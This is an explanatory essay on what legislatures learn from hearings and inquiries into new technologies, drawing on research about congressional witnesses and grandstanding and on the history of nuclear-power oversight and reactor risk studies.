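# What legislatures have learned from hearings and inquiries into new technologies

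## What is a legislative inquiry, and how can we tell whether it taught lawmakers anything?

A legislative inquiry is an investigation by a committee of lawmakers into one subject. The committee may hold hearings, which are formal and usually public sessions where witnesses testify and answer questions. It may also request documents, interview people privately, visit sites and write a report. English parliamentary committees were already ordering witnesses to attend and bring papers in the early 17th century. In the United States, most accounts date the first congressional investigation to 1792, when the House of Representatives looked into a battle that General Arthur St. Clair had lost to a coalition of Native American tribes. That committee obtained papers from the War and Treasury departments and testimony from cabinet officers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional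 Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook by Congress's non-partisan research staff. Legislatures have since used the same tools to understand technologies that few of their members knew well, including nuclear power, biotechnology, social media and artificial intelligence.

### Why the developer usually knows more

Legislators have to make rules about subjects they have no training in. *Hearings on the Hill*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, uses the arrival of COVID-19 as its example. The word "coronavirus" came up in two congressional hearings in 2019 and in more than fifty during the first two weeks of March 2020. On March 3, Senator Lamar Alexander, who chaired the Senate's health committee, called four senior health officials and listed their experience with Ebola and earlier epidemics as the reason to trust them. He also said that most people in the country were at low risk.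 The committee could not easily have found better witnesses, but much of what the senators needed to know about the virus was not yet known.

When a commercial technology is new, its developer holds much of what is known about it. The developer ran the tests, chose what to measure, and keeps the records of faults and complaints, while outside scientists can often examine only the finished product. In an older industry such as aviation, a committee can ask regulators, who have collected accident reports for decades. A new technology may have no regulator yet, and its developer may have no duty to report anything. The developer also has reasons to keep its records private, since they could help competitors or people who sue. Even an engineer who answers every question truthfully will leave out whatever no member knew to ask about. Former employees, academics and rival firms can supply some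 of the missing information, though they too have an interest in what lawmakers conclude.

In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Senate investigation into the Justice Department's failure to prosecute after the Teapot Dome scandal. The former Attorney General's brother had refused to appear as a witness. The justices reasoned that a legislature cannot legislate wisely without information about the conditions it means to change, and that it must often get this information from others. Because requests often fail and volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete", committees need a way to compel people to provide it. They usually use a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents, though enforcing it may take a prosecutor or a court. The justices also said that an inquiry must serve lawmaking and that neither chamber has a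 general power to look into private affairs. In 1975 the Court accepted that investigators will go up some "blind alleys" and that a valid inquiry needs no predictable result, which leaves room for a committee that does not yet know what a technology does.

### The main formats

| Format | Who runs it | Oath | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single public hearing | One committee, whose chair has the main say over witnesses | Often in Congress, seldom in the UK | A transcript and written statements |
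| Series of hearings | The same committee, over weeks or months | Often in Congress, seldom in the UK | A longer record, sometimes a report |
| Document-based investigation | Committee staff, who request or subpoena internal records and question employees | Yes for depositions, usually not for informal interviews | A report with supporting documents, often a hearing as well |
| Closed briefing or forum | A chair or party leaders, by invitation | Usually not | Little or no public record |
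| Task force | Members whom party or chamber leaders pick, often from several committees | Usually not | A report with recommendations |
| Select committee | In Congress, members assigned to one particular purpose; in the UK, a committee that is often permanent | Often in Congress, seldom in the UK | A report |
| Mixed commission | Legislators and outside experts sitting together, as in the German Bundestag's Enquete commissions | Usually not | A long report, sometimes with dissents |
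| Scrutiny of a draft bill | A committee that takes evidence on a text before its formal introduction, a familiar practice in the UK | Seldom | A report proposing changes to the text |
| Independent commission created by statute | Appointees whom legislative leaders choose, wholly or in part | Depends on the statute | A final report, after which the commission closes |

An oath affects how a false answer can be punished. *Types of Committee Hearings* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that witnesses before Congress often swear one, and are most likely to do so, and to appear under subpoena, at investigative hearings, which usually examine alleged wrongdoing. In the UK, the *Parliamentary Witnesses Oaths Act 1871* allows any House of Commons committee to administer an oath, but few do. Horne (2015), in *Evidence under oath, perjury and parliamentary privilege*, quotes the standard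 manual of parliamentary procedure, which reserves the practice for inquiries "of a judicial or other special nature". When the Public Accounts Committee put the tax authority's chief lawyer on oath during the 2010–15 Parliament, a former Clerk of the House publicly called it unreasonable. In Britain, a false answer given without an oath is punishable only as contempt, a finding that someone has defied the legislature, which may not lead to a penalty. Even for sworn evidence, Horne reports no record of anyone being punished for perjury since the governing Act of 1911. British committees therefore have to rely mostly on checking answers against other evidence.

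Hearings are the part of an investigation that the public sees. Most of the rest consists of phone calls between staff, voluntary briefings and informal document requests, according to the Congressional Research Service. Committees with the necessary authority can also take depositions, which are private, transcribed interviews under oath. In the House, a committee's lawyers may conduct them with no member in the room. Witnesses may speak more candidly there than in public, and staff can find out before a hearing who knows the facts. Public testimony can also give staff leads to pursue in private. In the Senate's Watergate investigation, the White House adviser John Dean suggested in testimony that the Oval Office might have a taping system. Staff followed up, another official, Alexander Butterfield, confirmed it, and the tapes became the most important evidence against President Nixon. People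 may also speak candidly in closed briefings and forums, and a company may disclose trade secrets there, but without a transcript nobody outside the room can check what it disclosed.

Select committees and commissions suit subjects that no single committee covers. In April 2020, the House created a select subcommittee on the coronavirus crisis because many committees shared responsibility for the pandemic. A statutory commission moves the work out of the legislature. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts 174 of them since 1989, including one on artificial intelligence from 2018 and one on emerging biotechnology from 2021. Commissions can bring in experts and work on one problem full time, and some have subpoena power. But their recommendations are not binding, and critics complain that Congress mostly ignores them and creates commissions to avoid hard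 decisions. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus, 2022) notes that some commissions had less than six months to report and others had three years or more, and that appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices can alone take six months. A short deadline therefore leaves little time for original investigation, but if the technology changes every few months, a report with a long deadline may describe products that are no longer on sale.

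### What a hearing is for

Congress has four formal types of hearing: legislative, oversight, investigative and, in the Senate, confirmation of the president's nominees. The official aim of all four is to gather information. Members may want to learn about a subject, build support for a bill, make an agency account for its work, establish how an event happened, or draw public attention to a problem, and one hearing can serve several of these aims.

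Who gets invited to testify depends largely on whether a bill already exists. Ban, Park and You argue in *How Are Politicians Informed* that a chair who has not yet taken a position is freer to hear from experts on the subject. Once there is a bill, the chair has more reason to invite groups whose support will help to pass it. The chair has the final say over the main witness list, although the minority party in Congress may call its own witnesses on at least one day. At a Senate hearing on children's online safety in February 2023, Senator Dick Durbin introduced two witnesses who had been personally affected by the problem and who, he explained, had come to advocate change. Such testimony can move a committee to act, but it is less likely to teach members how a recommendation algorithm works.

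A hearing can achieve what its chair intended even if members learn nothing. It may win votes for a bill, or extract a promise from a nominee that senators can quote back a year later. Publicity is also a respectable purpose. Woodrow Wilson, then a scholar, argued in 1885 that informing the public was a more important task for Congress than lawmaking. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not "expose for the sake of exposure", but that limit leaves ample room for grandstanding, in which members use question time to send political messages instead of seeking information. Grandstanding may be a rational electoral strategy, but it leaves less time for questioning.

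### Two tests and four questions

Two tests can help judge whether lawmakers learned something from an inquiry and whether the learning outlived it. An inquiry yields usable knowledge if it produces a finding that was new to lawmakers, that someone could check, and that informed a later decision. It yields durable oversight if it leaves behind a power, duty or routine that keeps producing information after the inquiry has ended. In practice, applying these tests means answering four questions.

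An inquiry taught lawmakers something if it gave them information they did not already have, even if engineers did. Kenneth Lowande's typology, which appears in the oversight manual, helps identify new knowledge by dividing the contents of oversight reports into findings about past events, evaluations of those events, predictions and recommendations. A reader can check a finding against records today but must wait to check a prediction. Recommendations are proposals, so a report that contains little else may be sensible but offer no new knowledge.

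How lawmakers obtained information affects how easily others can check it. An executive's assurance at a hearing rests on one person's word, but anyone with access to a dated test log can compare it with other logs. The method also shows which of the committee's powers mattered. If a company sent the log in reply to a polite letter, the committee's power to issue subpoenas may have encouraged it to cooperate, but the committee did not obtain the log by subpoena.

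The best evidence that lawmakers used an inquiry is a provision or decision that one can trace to a particular piece of testimony. Senator Richard Blumenthal offered something like this at an AI hearing in September 2023, when he told witnesses that proposals in a draft framework matched specific comments by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others. But he was a chair thanking his witnesses, so he may have overstated their influence, and the framework was not yet law. Regulators, courts and other committees may also use an inquiry's results, though other committees do so less often than one might expect. A House committee that reviewed the committee system in the 1970s found that one committee's results seldom reached another in time.

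One way to judge an inquiry is by what it left operating years later. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators regularly inspect a sample of what agencies do, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which rules and procedures let citizens and interest groups raise complaints. Either kind can outlast an inquiry, whether as an annual inspection (a patrol) or a protected channel for employees' complaints (an alarm). Sometimes an inquiry leads to a permanent committee. The Senate's Truman Committee, which began investigating fraud and mismanagement in the war programme in 1941, ended in 1948, and its functions passed to the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which still exists.

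Suppose that home batteries begin to catch fire. A committee calls the manufacturer's chief executive, who testifies that overheating affects about one unit in 50,000. The hearing leads the evening news, but lawmakers have learned nothing, because that figure was already in the company's brochure. Staff then request the company's fault log, which shows a rate of one unit in 4,000, and confirm the pattern against fire-service records. The next year a statute requires manufacturers to report every overheating to the safety regulator, and the bill's sponsors cite the log. The inquiry passes the test of usable knowledge because the higher fault rate was new, it came from a document that staff could check, and lawmakers used it. It also passes the test of durable oversight if, five years later, the reports still arrive and an analyst reads them. It fails that test if the regulator has lost the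 analyst and the reports go unread, even though the law still requires them.

### The attribution problem

Even in the battery case, the committee might not deserve the credit, because the regulator could have drafted the same reporting rule before the committee met. A law that follows an inquiry may have been coming anyway, since the accident or scandal that leads legislators to hold hearings often also makes them want a law. The oversight manual contains a real example. In 2014 Congress investigated long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and passed legislation on the problem. But Congress got involved because CNN, other media and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs had already reported on the waits. The congressional investigations may have shaped what the law contained, but they can hardly be credited with discovering the problem.

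Three checks can reduce, though not remove, doubt about whether an inquiry influenced a law: whether a draft of the law existed before the first hearing, whether a particular clause addresses a particular finding, and whether comparable legislatures passed the same law without an inquiry. An inquiry can also look like a failure even though it changed something, as when a company fixes a fault the week before its executives testify and no law follows.

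The choice of cases also introduces bias. People remember Watergate because the tapes turned up. Most hearings leave a transcript that few people read, and nobody writes their history. Famous inquiries therefore succeed more often than inquiries in general, and a feature that the famous successes share, such as a subpoena or a dramatic insider witness, may be just as common among the forgotten failures. People also remember notoriously bad hearings, so the missing cases are mostly ordinary ones. Studies of thousands of hearings avoid much of this bias, but they can measure what witnesses said far more easily than what committee members did with the information.

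## Do hearings in general inform legislators?

*Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban and colleagues, is the largest study of hearings in general. It covers 74,082 hearings that congressional committees held between 1960 and 2018, with the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses. This study and several smaller ones show fairly well whom committees listen to and how members use their speaking time, but they provide mostly indirect evidence of what members learn.

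### Who testifies

To classify the witnesses, the researchers compiled about a million organisation names from lobbying records, campaign donations, lists of federal agencies and similar sources, and assigned each to one of 18 types, such as corporation, labour union or religious body. They then matched the witnesses to the list, partly by hand. Executive-branch officials made up 25 percent of witnesses. State and local governments supplied 10.6 percent, corporations 8.9 percent, and think tanks and universities 8.5 percent. Only 2.8 percent were citizens who represented no organisation.

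Far fewer people testify before Congress now than in the 1970s. The number of witnesses peaked at 29,665 in House committees in 1977–78 and at 17,027 in the Senate in 1973–74. By the end of the period studied, it had fallen to about a fifth of the peak, although missing transcripts exaggerate the drop in the last two years. Ban and colleagues suggest that the number fell because a 1995 reform cut the number of subcommittees, party leaders took power from committee chairs, and fundraising took up more of members' time. A shorter witness list leaves less room for anyone who might contradict the main witness, though a committee can still learn a lot from four good ones.

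Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) coded close to 22,000 hearings from 1971 to 2010 as "positional" if every witness took the same position, and as "exploratory" if the committee heard a range of opinion or neutral analysis. On average 69 percent were exploratory, according to their summary in LegBranch's *Evaluating Congress's information processing capacity*. The figure was at least 75 percent for defence and energy but closer to 55 percent for commerce. Hearings on science and technology became less one-sided over the period, while those on health and social welfare became more so. A hearing with two rival lobbyists and no independent expert also counts as exploratory, so the coding is generous.

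### Can a word count measure information?

Ban and colleagues also measured how much analytical information witnesses provided. They defined this as claims about a policy that could be shown false, such as a forecast that a rule will cut accidents by a tenth, rather than opinions about the rule. Using transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016, they counted each witness's uses of 134 keywords, most of them word stems such as "estim", "caus", "risk" and "test", along with the percent and dollar signs. They then divided that count by the total number of words the witness spoke at the hearing.

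Officials and researchers used the highest share of keywords, and unaffiliated citizens and religious representatives the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 extra keywords in an average testimony of 1,923 words. Witness type, committee, subject and the other factors in the model explained only about 15 percent of the variation, so most of it was among witnesses who were similar on those factors.

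To check the measure, two trained research assistants compared 1,000 pairs of paragraphs, drawn from a sample of 100, and chose the more analytical one in each pair. Their judgements correlated with the keyword share at 0.6, so it accounts for a little over a third of the variation in their judgements. That is good enough to compare averages across thousands of witnesses, but not to grade a single hearing. One of the highest-scoring statements was an unfinished question, containing no information, in which a witness asked whether a member meant higher costs overall. One of the lowest-scoring was a specific claim that an investigator could check, about how a plumber had apparently discovered a secret site by watching bomb-disposal officers go in. Similarly, an engineer who described a fault that managers had ignored might score low, while an executive who recited percentages would score high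 whether or not they were true.

Ban, Park and You (2022), in *Bureaucrats in Congress*, acknowledge that a word list may be incomplete, that it usually gives every word equal weight, and that the same word can have different meanings. They instead had people judge a sample of statements and trained software to imitate those judgments. This makes the measure more accurate, but it still cannot show whether members already knew what the witness told them.

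In *Hearings on the Hill* (2024), Ban and colleagues revise their totals slightly, to 731,810 witnesses at 74,077 hearings from 1961 to 2018. In House hearings on climate change, the types of witness who scored well on the keyword measure of analytical testimony also cited more research, which independently supports the measure. They also find that witnesses give more analytical testimony when more members attend and speak, and less when a committee is more polarised. These two results are less secure, because neither factor had a detectable effect on the keyword share in the earlier article's statistical model, although witnesses before more polarised committees said less overall.

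### How politics shapes the witness list

The witness lists largely fit the argument that chairs look for experts before a bill exists and for allies afterwards. Ban and colleagues found that House hearings without a bill had higher shares of officials, researchers and corporate witnesses. Hearings on a specific bill had more witnesses of more varied types, and higher shares from labour unions, trade associations and membership groups. Companies therefore make up a larger share of witnesses when members know least about the subject.

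Experts and interest groups are not always easy to tell apart, and a witness's affiliation is only a rough guide to what they know. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* describes a study of every House hearing on environmental protection from 1988 to 2014. When a hearing considered a bill, about one more environmental organisation testified, and many of these organisations do their own research. The researchers concluded that committees turn to expert groups when they have to write law. Their example, a July 2011 hearing on wildlife bills, is less convincing, because the four witnesses from environmental organisations, out of six in total, included representatives of Safari Club International, which represents hunters, and a foundation that an actor had set up.

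Party conflict also affects who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of officials among witnesses was 2.6 percentage points lower. The share from think tanks and universities was two points higher, a rise of about a fifth, and the share from Congress's own staff and agencies was about one point higher. The pattern was strongest on issues that the president had stressed in State of the Union addresses, and there was little difference on other issues. The replacements also tend to be analytical witnesses, so committees may lose little general expertise, but they hear less from people who run the programmes and see how they work.

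In *Bureaucrats in Congress*, Ban and colleagues found that the officials who do appear also give significantly less analytical information under divided government, at both legislative and oversight hearings. Other witnesses did not change in this way, which suggests that officials were holding back and that the hearings had not become less serious. The researchers had expected political appointees to share less than career staff, but found no significant difference. Their personnel data left out the Defense Department and some other agencies.

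Committees also need help to find good witnesses. Those that had relied most on the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own agency for studying new technologies, invited fewer researchers after it closed in 1995. These results on who gets invited come from House hearings that the researchers classed as legislative. They excluded hearings whose descriptions contained words such as "oversight" or "investigation", so their findings may not apply to an inquiry into one company's conduct.

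### What members do with their time

Each member typically has five minutes to question witnesses. Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand* measures how strongly members' statements lean towards grandstanding. She gave online workers pairs of paragraphs from House hearings and asked which was more opinionated or grandstanding. Of the 387 workers who volunteered, 169 passed a test, and they made 30,000 comparisons among 3,000 paragraphs. Park then trained statistical models to predict the ratings and applied them to 1,026,677 statements members made at 12,820 hearings from 1997 to 2016. On 300 paragraphs she had held back from training, the predictions correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.70.

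Park counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced someone, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass a witness. Some such statements also seek information. In one training example, a member said they were passionate about a programme and then asked why an agency wanted to cut it by nearly 40 percent. The workers rating the statements learned to treat this as grandstanding, but the official still had to explain the cut. The score only ranks statements against each other, so it doesn't show what share of a hearing is grandstanding.

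Members grandstand more when they have less power to legislate. On a grandstanding scale from 0 to 100, the same member scored 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when government was divided, and 1.3 points higher when it was unified. Ordinary members of the most powerful committees, where chairs introduce most of the important bills, averaged 47.9 on those committees and 45.4 on their others. These differences are modest, since a typical member's score varied by about 4.3 points. The Armed Services Committee scored fairly low, even though members generally grandstand more on foreign and security policy. Park suggests this is because the committee must write a major defence bill every year. The average score hardly rose over the two decades.

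*Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (LSE, 2024) also predicts that grandstanding will continue unless hearings focus on specific proposals. This complicates the findings about bills, because early, exploratory hearings tend to attract better-informed witnesses, but members without a proposal to discuss have more reason to make speeches. The paper reports signs that technology policy is changing as content moderation and recommendation algorithms become more prominent political issues.

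In their 2026 conference paper *Scientists in Congress*, Ban, Park and You scored members' questions to researchers for grandstanding and analytical engagement, using transcripts from 1997 to 2018. Members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned researchers, particularly those from think tanks and on polarised issues. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, especially when the witness came from a university. Members whose constituents had less education also grandstanded more towards researchers. So even if inviting experts improves the testimony, it may not improve members' questions.

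But an aggressive question can still get a useful answer. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande asked congressional staff to judge separately how informative and how confrontational exchanges at oversight hearings were. Members of the president's party were less confrontational but drew out as much information as their colleagues. This helps explain why Park found more grandstanding at hearings where more members spoke, while *Hearings on the Hill* reports more analytical testimony at such hearings.

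### When expert claims persuade

Good testimony has no effect if lawmakers do not believe it or have no use for it. Esterling (2004), in *The Political Economy of Expertise*, studied three policy debates: emissions trading, in which polluters buy and sell permits; school choice; and health maintenance organisations, a form of managed health insurance. He concluded that lawmakers' use of expert information depended on how uncertain and ambiguous the available knowledge was. Knowledge was firmest on emissions trading, because the Environmental Protection Agency had already experimented with it. The concepts were ambiguous in the school choice debate, as were the research methods in the debate over health maintenance organisations. Esterling also argues that interest groups can help, because they have reason to push Congress to examine the research and adopt policies that are likely to work.

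Three cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that expert claims are likely to be least persuasive when a product is newest, unless a public body has already run its own trials.

Persuasive experts can testify only if they are invited. Park studied the choice of witnesses in *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings*, with 135 students at New York University. In groups of three, one student played a committee chair, one a minority member, and one the decision-maker, who represented the full legislature. A computer hid a prize in one of two boxes, and the decision-maker had to pick one. The chair could first pay for a hearing, at which the chair chose two witnesses and the minority member chose one. Each witness was either an advocate, who always named the same box, or a neutral witness, who named the correct box 80 percent of the time.

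With no hearing, the decision-maker has a 50 percent chance of being right. One neutral witness raises this to 80 percent. A second adds nothing on average, because two witnesses who disagree leave the decision-maker guessing. A third raises the chance to about 90 percent. In some sessions members earned a bonus for each advocate, which represented the political benefit of airing their own views. A rational member invites a first neutral witness only if the 30-point gain in accuracy, multiplied by the value of a correct decision to that member, exceeds the bonus. When the two members wanted different boxes, a correct decision was worth half as much to each on average, so the gain was worth 15 points, less than a 20-point bonus.

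| Bonus per advocate | Members' interests | Decision-maker | Rounds with a hearing | Neutral witnesses, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shared | Impartial | 94% | 2.99 |
| 20 points | Shared | Impartial | 97% | 1.15 |
| 20 points | Opposed | Impartial | 98% | 0.40 |
| 10 points | Opposed | Impartial | 73% | 0.70 |
| 10 points | Opposed | Sides with the chair | 25% | 0.17 |

In the first three conditions, chairs held hearings almost every time while the neutral witnesses nearly disappeared, so a count of hearings alone would not have shown the change. When the decision-maker already sided with the chair, hearings became rare, and the minority member invited most of the few neutral witnesses. The sample was small, and the drop from 1.15 to 0.40 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance when Park compared whole sessions. The students also knew exactly which witnesses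 were biased, whereas a real committee often does not, and its best-informed witness may work for the company under discussion.

### Are hearings just theatre?

Sceptics can point to many hearings that did little to inform legislators. A 1954 study by Ralph Huitt, which Park cites, found that the Senate banking committee's 1946 hearings on price controls only reinforced the views members already held. Park also describes hearings on the 2012 attack in Benghazi, Libya, at which members spent so long on their own opinions that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had almost no time to answer. Pielke, a witness at one Senate hearing, writes in *Mr. Pielke Goes to Washington* that majority senators engaged with several of the minority's experts only to discuss who funded their organisations. Voters may even reward such behaviour. *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023) tested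 this with House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. An earlier draft, quoted in Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021), reported that members' vote share tends to rise when they grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress.

One reply is that legislators learn mostly outside the public session. Staff speak to experts while they choose witnesses and draft questions, and witnesses submit written statements that are often more detailed than their spoken ones. A scheduled hearing also forces both the committee and the company to prepare. Most statistical research does not measure this work. Scholars often measure oversight by counting hearings, and Park kept only the spoken parts of her transcripts.

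*Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) describes a case in which legislators learned from documents. After news reports exposed a Facebook group called "I'm 10-15", the House oversight committee investigated misconduct at Customs and Border Protection, the agency responsible for US borders. The Democratic majority fought the Trump administration for access to witnesses and unredacted records. More than two years later, a staff report added to what journalists had revealed. It concluded that the agency had known of the misconduct for years before the group became public and had punished offenders leniently.

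Written reports also give researchers something better to measure than the number of hearings. In *Partisan Knowledge Claims in Congressional Oversight*, Lowande and Weiss used a language model to apply Lowande's typology to committee reports published between 1993 and 2024. They argue that partisan investigators reveal more raw findings and make fewer recommendations than bipartisan teams because they need to show they have acquired expertise. If so, a partisan inquiry may be a good source of checkable facts even when its hearings are unpleasant to watch. The facts may still be one-sided, since investigators choose which to publish.

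The reply also has a weakness, because private learning is easier to claim than to observe. None of these studies tested what members or their staff knew before and after a hearing.

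## What did inquiries into nuclear power find out, and did oversight follow?

For thirty years the US Congress left nuclear matters largely to one committee, which had a legal right to information that few other committees have had. Later investigators examined a disputed study of reactor accidents, and then the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Fukushima in Japan. They usually had weaker rights to information, but they told the public more.

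### A committee with a right to know

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency responsible for both nuclear weapons and peaceful uses of atomic energy. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives. The Act required the AEC to keep them "fully and currently informed", and they insisted on hearing about decisions while these were still pending. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department and required every other agency to give the committee any information it requested about the agency's atomic work.

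The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether the joint committee could be a model for overseeing intelligence agencies, gives an example of the difference this right made. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

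The committee could also act on what it learned. All bills on atomic energy went to it, and it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the power to write legislation. If the House and Senate passed different versions of a bill, committee members from both chambers negotiated the final text. From 1951, the AEC had to submit certain plans, such as sharing restricted data with another country, to the committee and wait 30 days before acting. The committee averaged about 20 staff at a time when the law allowed most committees four professionals and six clerks. It could also borrow experts from the AEC, which gave it technical knowledge but not an independent view.

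Its hearings on radioactive fallout, the debris that drifts down after a nuclear explosion, were probably its best work of public education. The AEC ran the weapons tests and was also the main source of information about their effects. Over eight days in May and June 1957, a subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield questioned scientists from inside and outside the government. The scientists explained how fallout travels and how strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bone, passes from soil into food. They disagreed about whether very small doses do any harm. Other members and the press could follow the argument in the printed record.

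The committee returned to the subject for four days in May 1959. Shortly before, its chair, Senator Clinton Anderson, had released a Defense Department letter with an estimate that debris stayed in the stratosphere for only about two years. The AEC had assumed a considerably longer time, in which more of the radioactivity would have decayed before the debris fell. Scientists could test the new estimate against air and soil samples. Later that year the federal government created a Federal Radiation Council to advise the president on exposure limits, a subject the AEC had dominated. The hearings probably helped bring this about, but public alarm was already strong, and the United States had suspended its nuclear tests in late 1958.

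### The accident estimates of 1957 and 1965

In 1957, while the committee was working on the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, it asked the AEC how bad a reactor accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory answered with a study known as WASH-740. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) gives the study's worst case as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. This assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. After polling experts, some of whom refused to give a number, the AEC put the odds at around one in a million per reactor per year of operation, but it admitted that nobody knew the true figure.

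In 1964 the committee asked for an update. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the US nuclear regulator, recounts that Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, warned that the same method might yield worse consequences because reactors had grown. A committee member expected newer containment buildings and safety systems to produce a favourable answer. As Pittman had warned, the new worst case was more severe, at perhaps 45,000 deaths.

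The AEC then tried to show that such an accident was too unlikely to worry about. One estimate, based on very limited operating data, could show only that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors running, that could mean two accidents a year. A second estimate combined judgement with failure data and put the odds between one in a hundred million and one in ten million billion per year. AEC staff considered these figures useless.

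The AEC told the joint committee that the update had found larger consequences, and did not publish it. It had met its duty to inform the committee, but had not informed other legislators or people living near reactors. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the update. The AEC refused and offered him a new study instead. It released the update in 1973, after Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups, threatened to sue.

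### Promoter or overseer?

In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Much of the evidence for this charge comes from people who knew the committee well. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who published the standard study of it in 1961, thought its essential feature was a "positive sense of mission", a shared aim of developing nuclear power. From late 1949 members urged a cautious Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to expand its programmes, and they defended the agency's budget against the House Appropriations Committee. Representative Craig Hosmer, a member, complained in 1960 that nobody could tell which matters the committee decided and which the AEC decided. If the committee was helping to make the AEC's decisions, it had less reason to look for faults in them.

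Defenders of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy can argue that it was independent of the executive branch. When the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information on the ground that he was also the president's confidential adviser, Anderson led the opposition, and Strauss declined another term in 1958. Green and Rosenthal also judged that American nuclear technology would have been considerably less advanced under ordinary committees. They credited the committee with unmatched influence over the executive, and this record led the 9/11 Commission to propose it as a model in 2004.

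The two sides are partly measuring different things, since a committee can be very good at getting reactors built and bad at finding out whether they are safe. In the fallout hearings, members aired an uncomfortable scientific dispute, but they were less willing to do so when the danger came from the civilian reactors they were promoting. Secrecy made such disputes easier to avoid. Few other members of Congress had the knowledge or the documents to disagree, so they usually accepted the single bill that the committee gave them.

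By the early 1970s some members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had doubts about its commitment to nuclear power. Critics argued that the Atomic Energy Commission could not both promote reactors and regulate them, and in 1974 Congress divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate research agency. That year the House also told its Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs to review civilian nuclear energy continuously. Environmental committees were claiming parts of the subject too. The House stripped the joint committee of its power in January 1977, and both chambers voted to abolish it that August.

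The duty to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed" outlasted the committee. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy abolished*, legal references to the committee now mean the House and Senate committees with jurisdiction over the subject. The Code still contains the "fully and currently informed" wording, which Congress also used for its two intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service asks whether those words still have the same force, since the joint committee's power depended heavily on its members' personalities and on an executive branch that seldom resisted.

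### How a committee corrected a risk estimate

The study that the AEC had offered Gravel became the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400. Saul Levine, an AEC employee on loan to the joint committee's staff, suggested that the committee request such a study, and in late 1971 it pressed the AEC to begin. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and eventually put nearly 60 people to work on the study. The AEC hoped for results that favored nuclear power, and its general manager thought the study would "bury" WASH-740. In September 1973 Rasmussen told the joint committee that he expected his results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power, which delighted Hosmer.

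Rasmussen's team calculated the odds of an accident by working through chains of failures. For each starting event, such as a broken pipe, they drew an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works. For each system they drew a fault tree, which traces its failure back to the pumps, valves, power supplies and human mistakes that could cause it. They multiplied the frequency of the starting event by the probability of each later failure to find how likely each chain was. They then added up the chains that end in a melted core to get the overall risk of a meltdown.

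Multiplying the failure rates of individual parts gives the right answer only if the parts fail independently. If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, both should fail together once in 10,000. But if one time in 1,000 a mechanic has made the same mistake on both and disabled them, they will fail together about eleven times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In a reactor with thousands of parts, analysts cannot be sure that they have thought of every such cause.

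The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, far higher than the one in a million the AEC had long assumed. However, the team expected most accidents to do less harm than earlier studies had suggested. Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on.

Few people read the full study, which was long and hard to follow, but many more read the executive summary that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued with the final version in October 1975. The summary described reactor accidents as much less likely than fires, dam failures, air crashes and earthquakes. The idea for such comparisons had come partly from James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who saw their value for public relations. The comparisons set air crashes, for which there were good records, beside core melts,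 which had never happened in a commercial reactor. The NRC's press release nevertheless called the final report "a soundly based and impressive work".

By then a second committee was taking an interest. The House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' *Oversight Hearings on Nuclear Energy* (1975) covers four days of testimony in April and May 1975, more than two years before Congress abolished the joint committee. Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, then devoted a hearing to the Reactor Safety Study on June 11, 1976. The printed record, the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' *Reactor safety study (Rasmussen report)* (1976), runs to 611 pages. (Bartel places the hearing in March 1977, but that is the date of a letter Udall wrote later.)

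Three days after the hearing, Udall sent eleven issues to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts who advised the NRC. He asked, for example, whether the study had enough data, and whether its method could account for several related errors, like those behind the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. In July the committee responded on seven of the issues (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1976). It thought the method was valuable, but said better data were needed to judge the estimates for rare and severe accidents.

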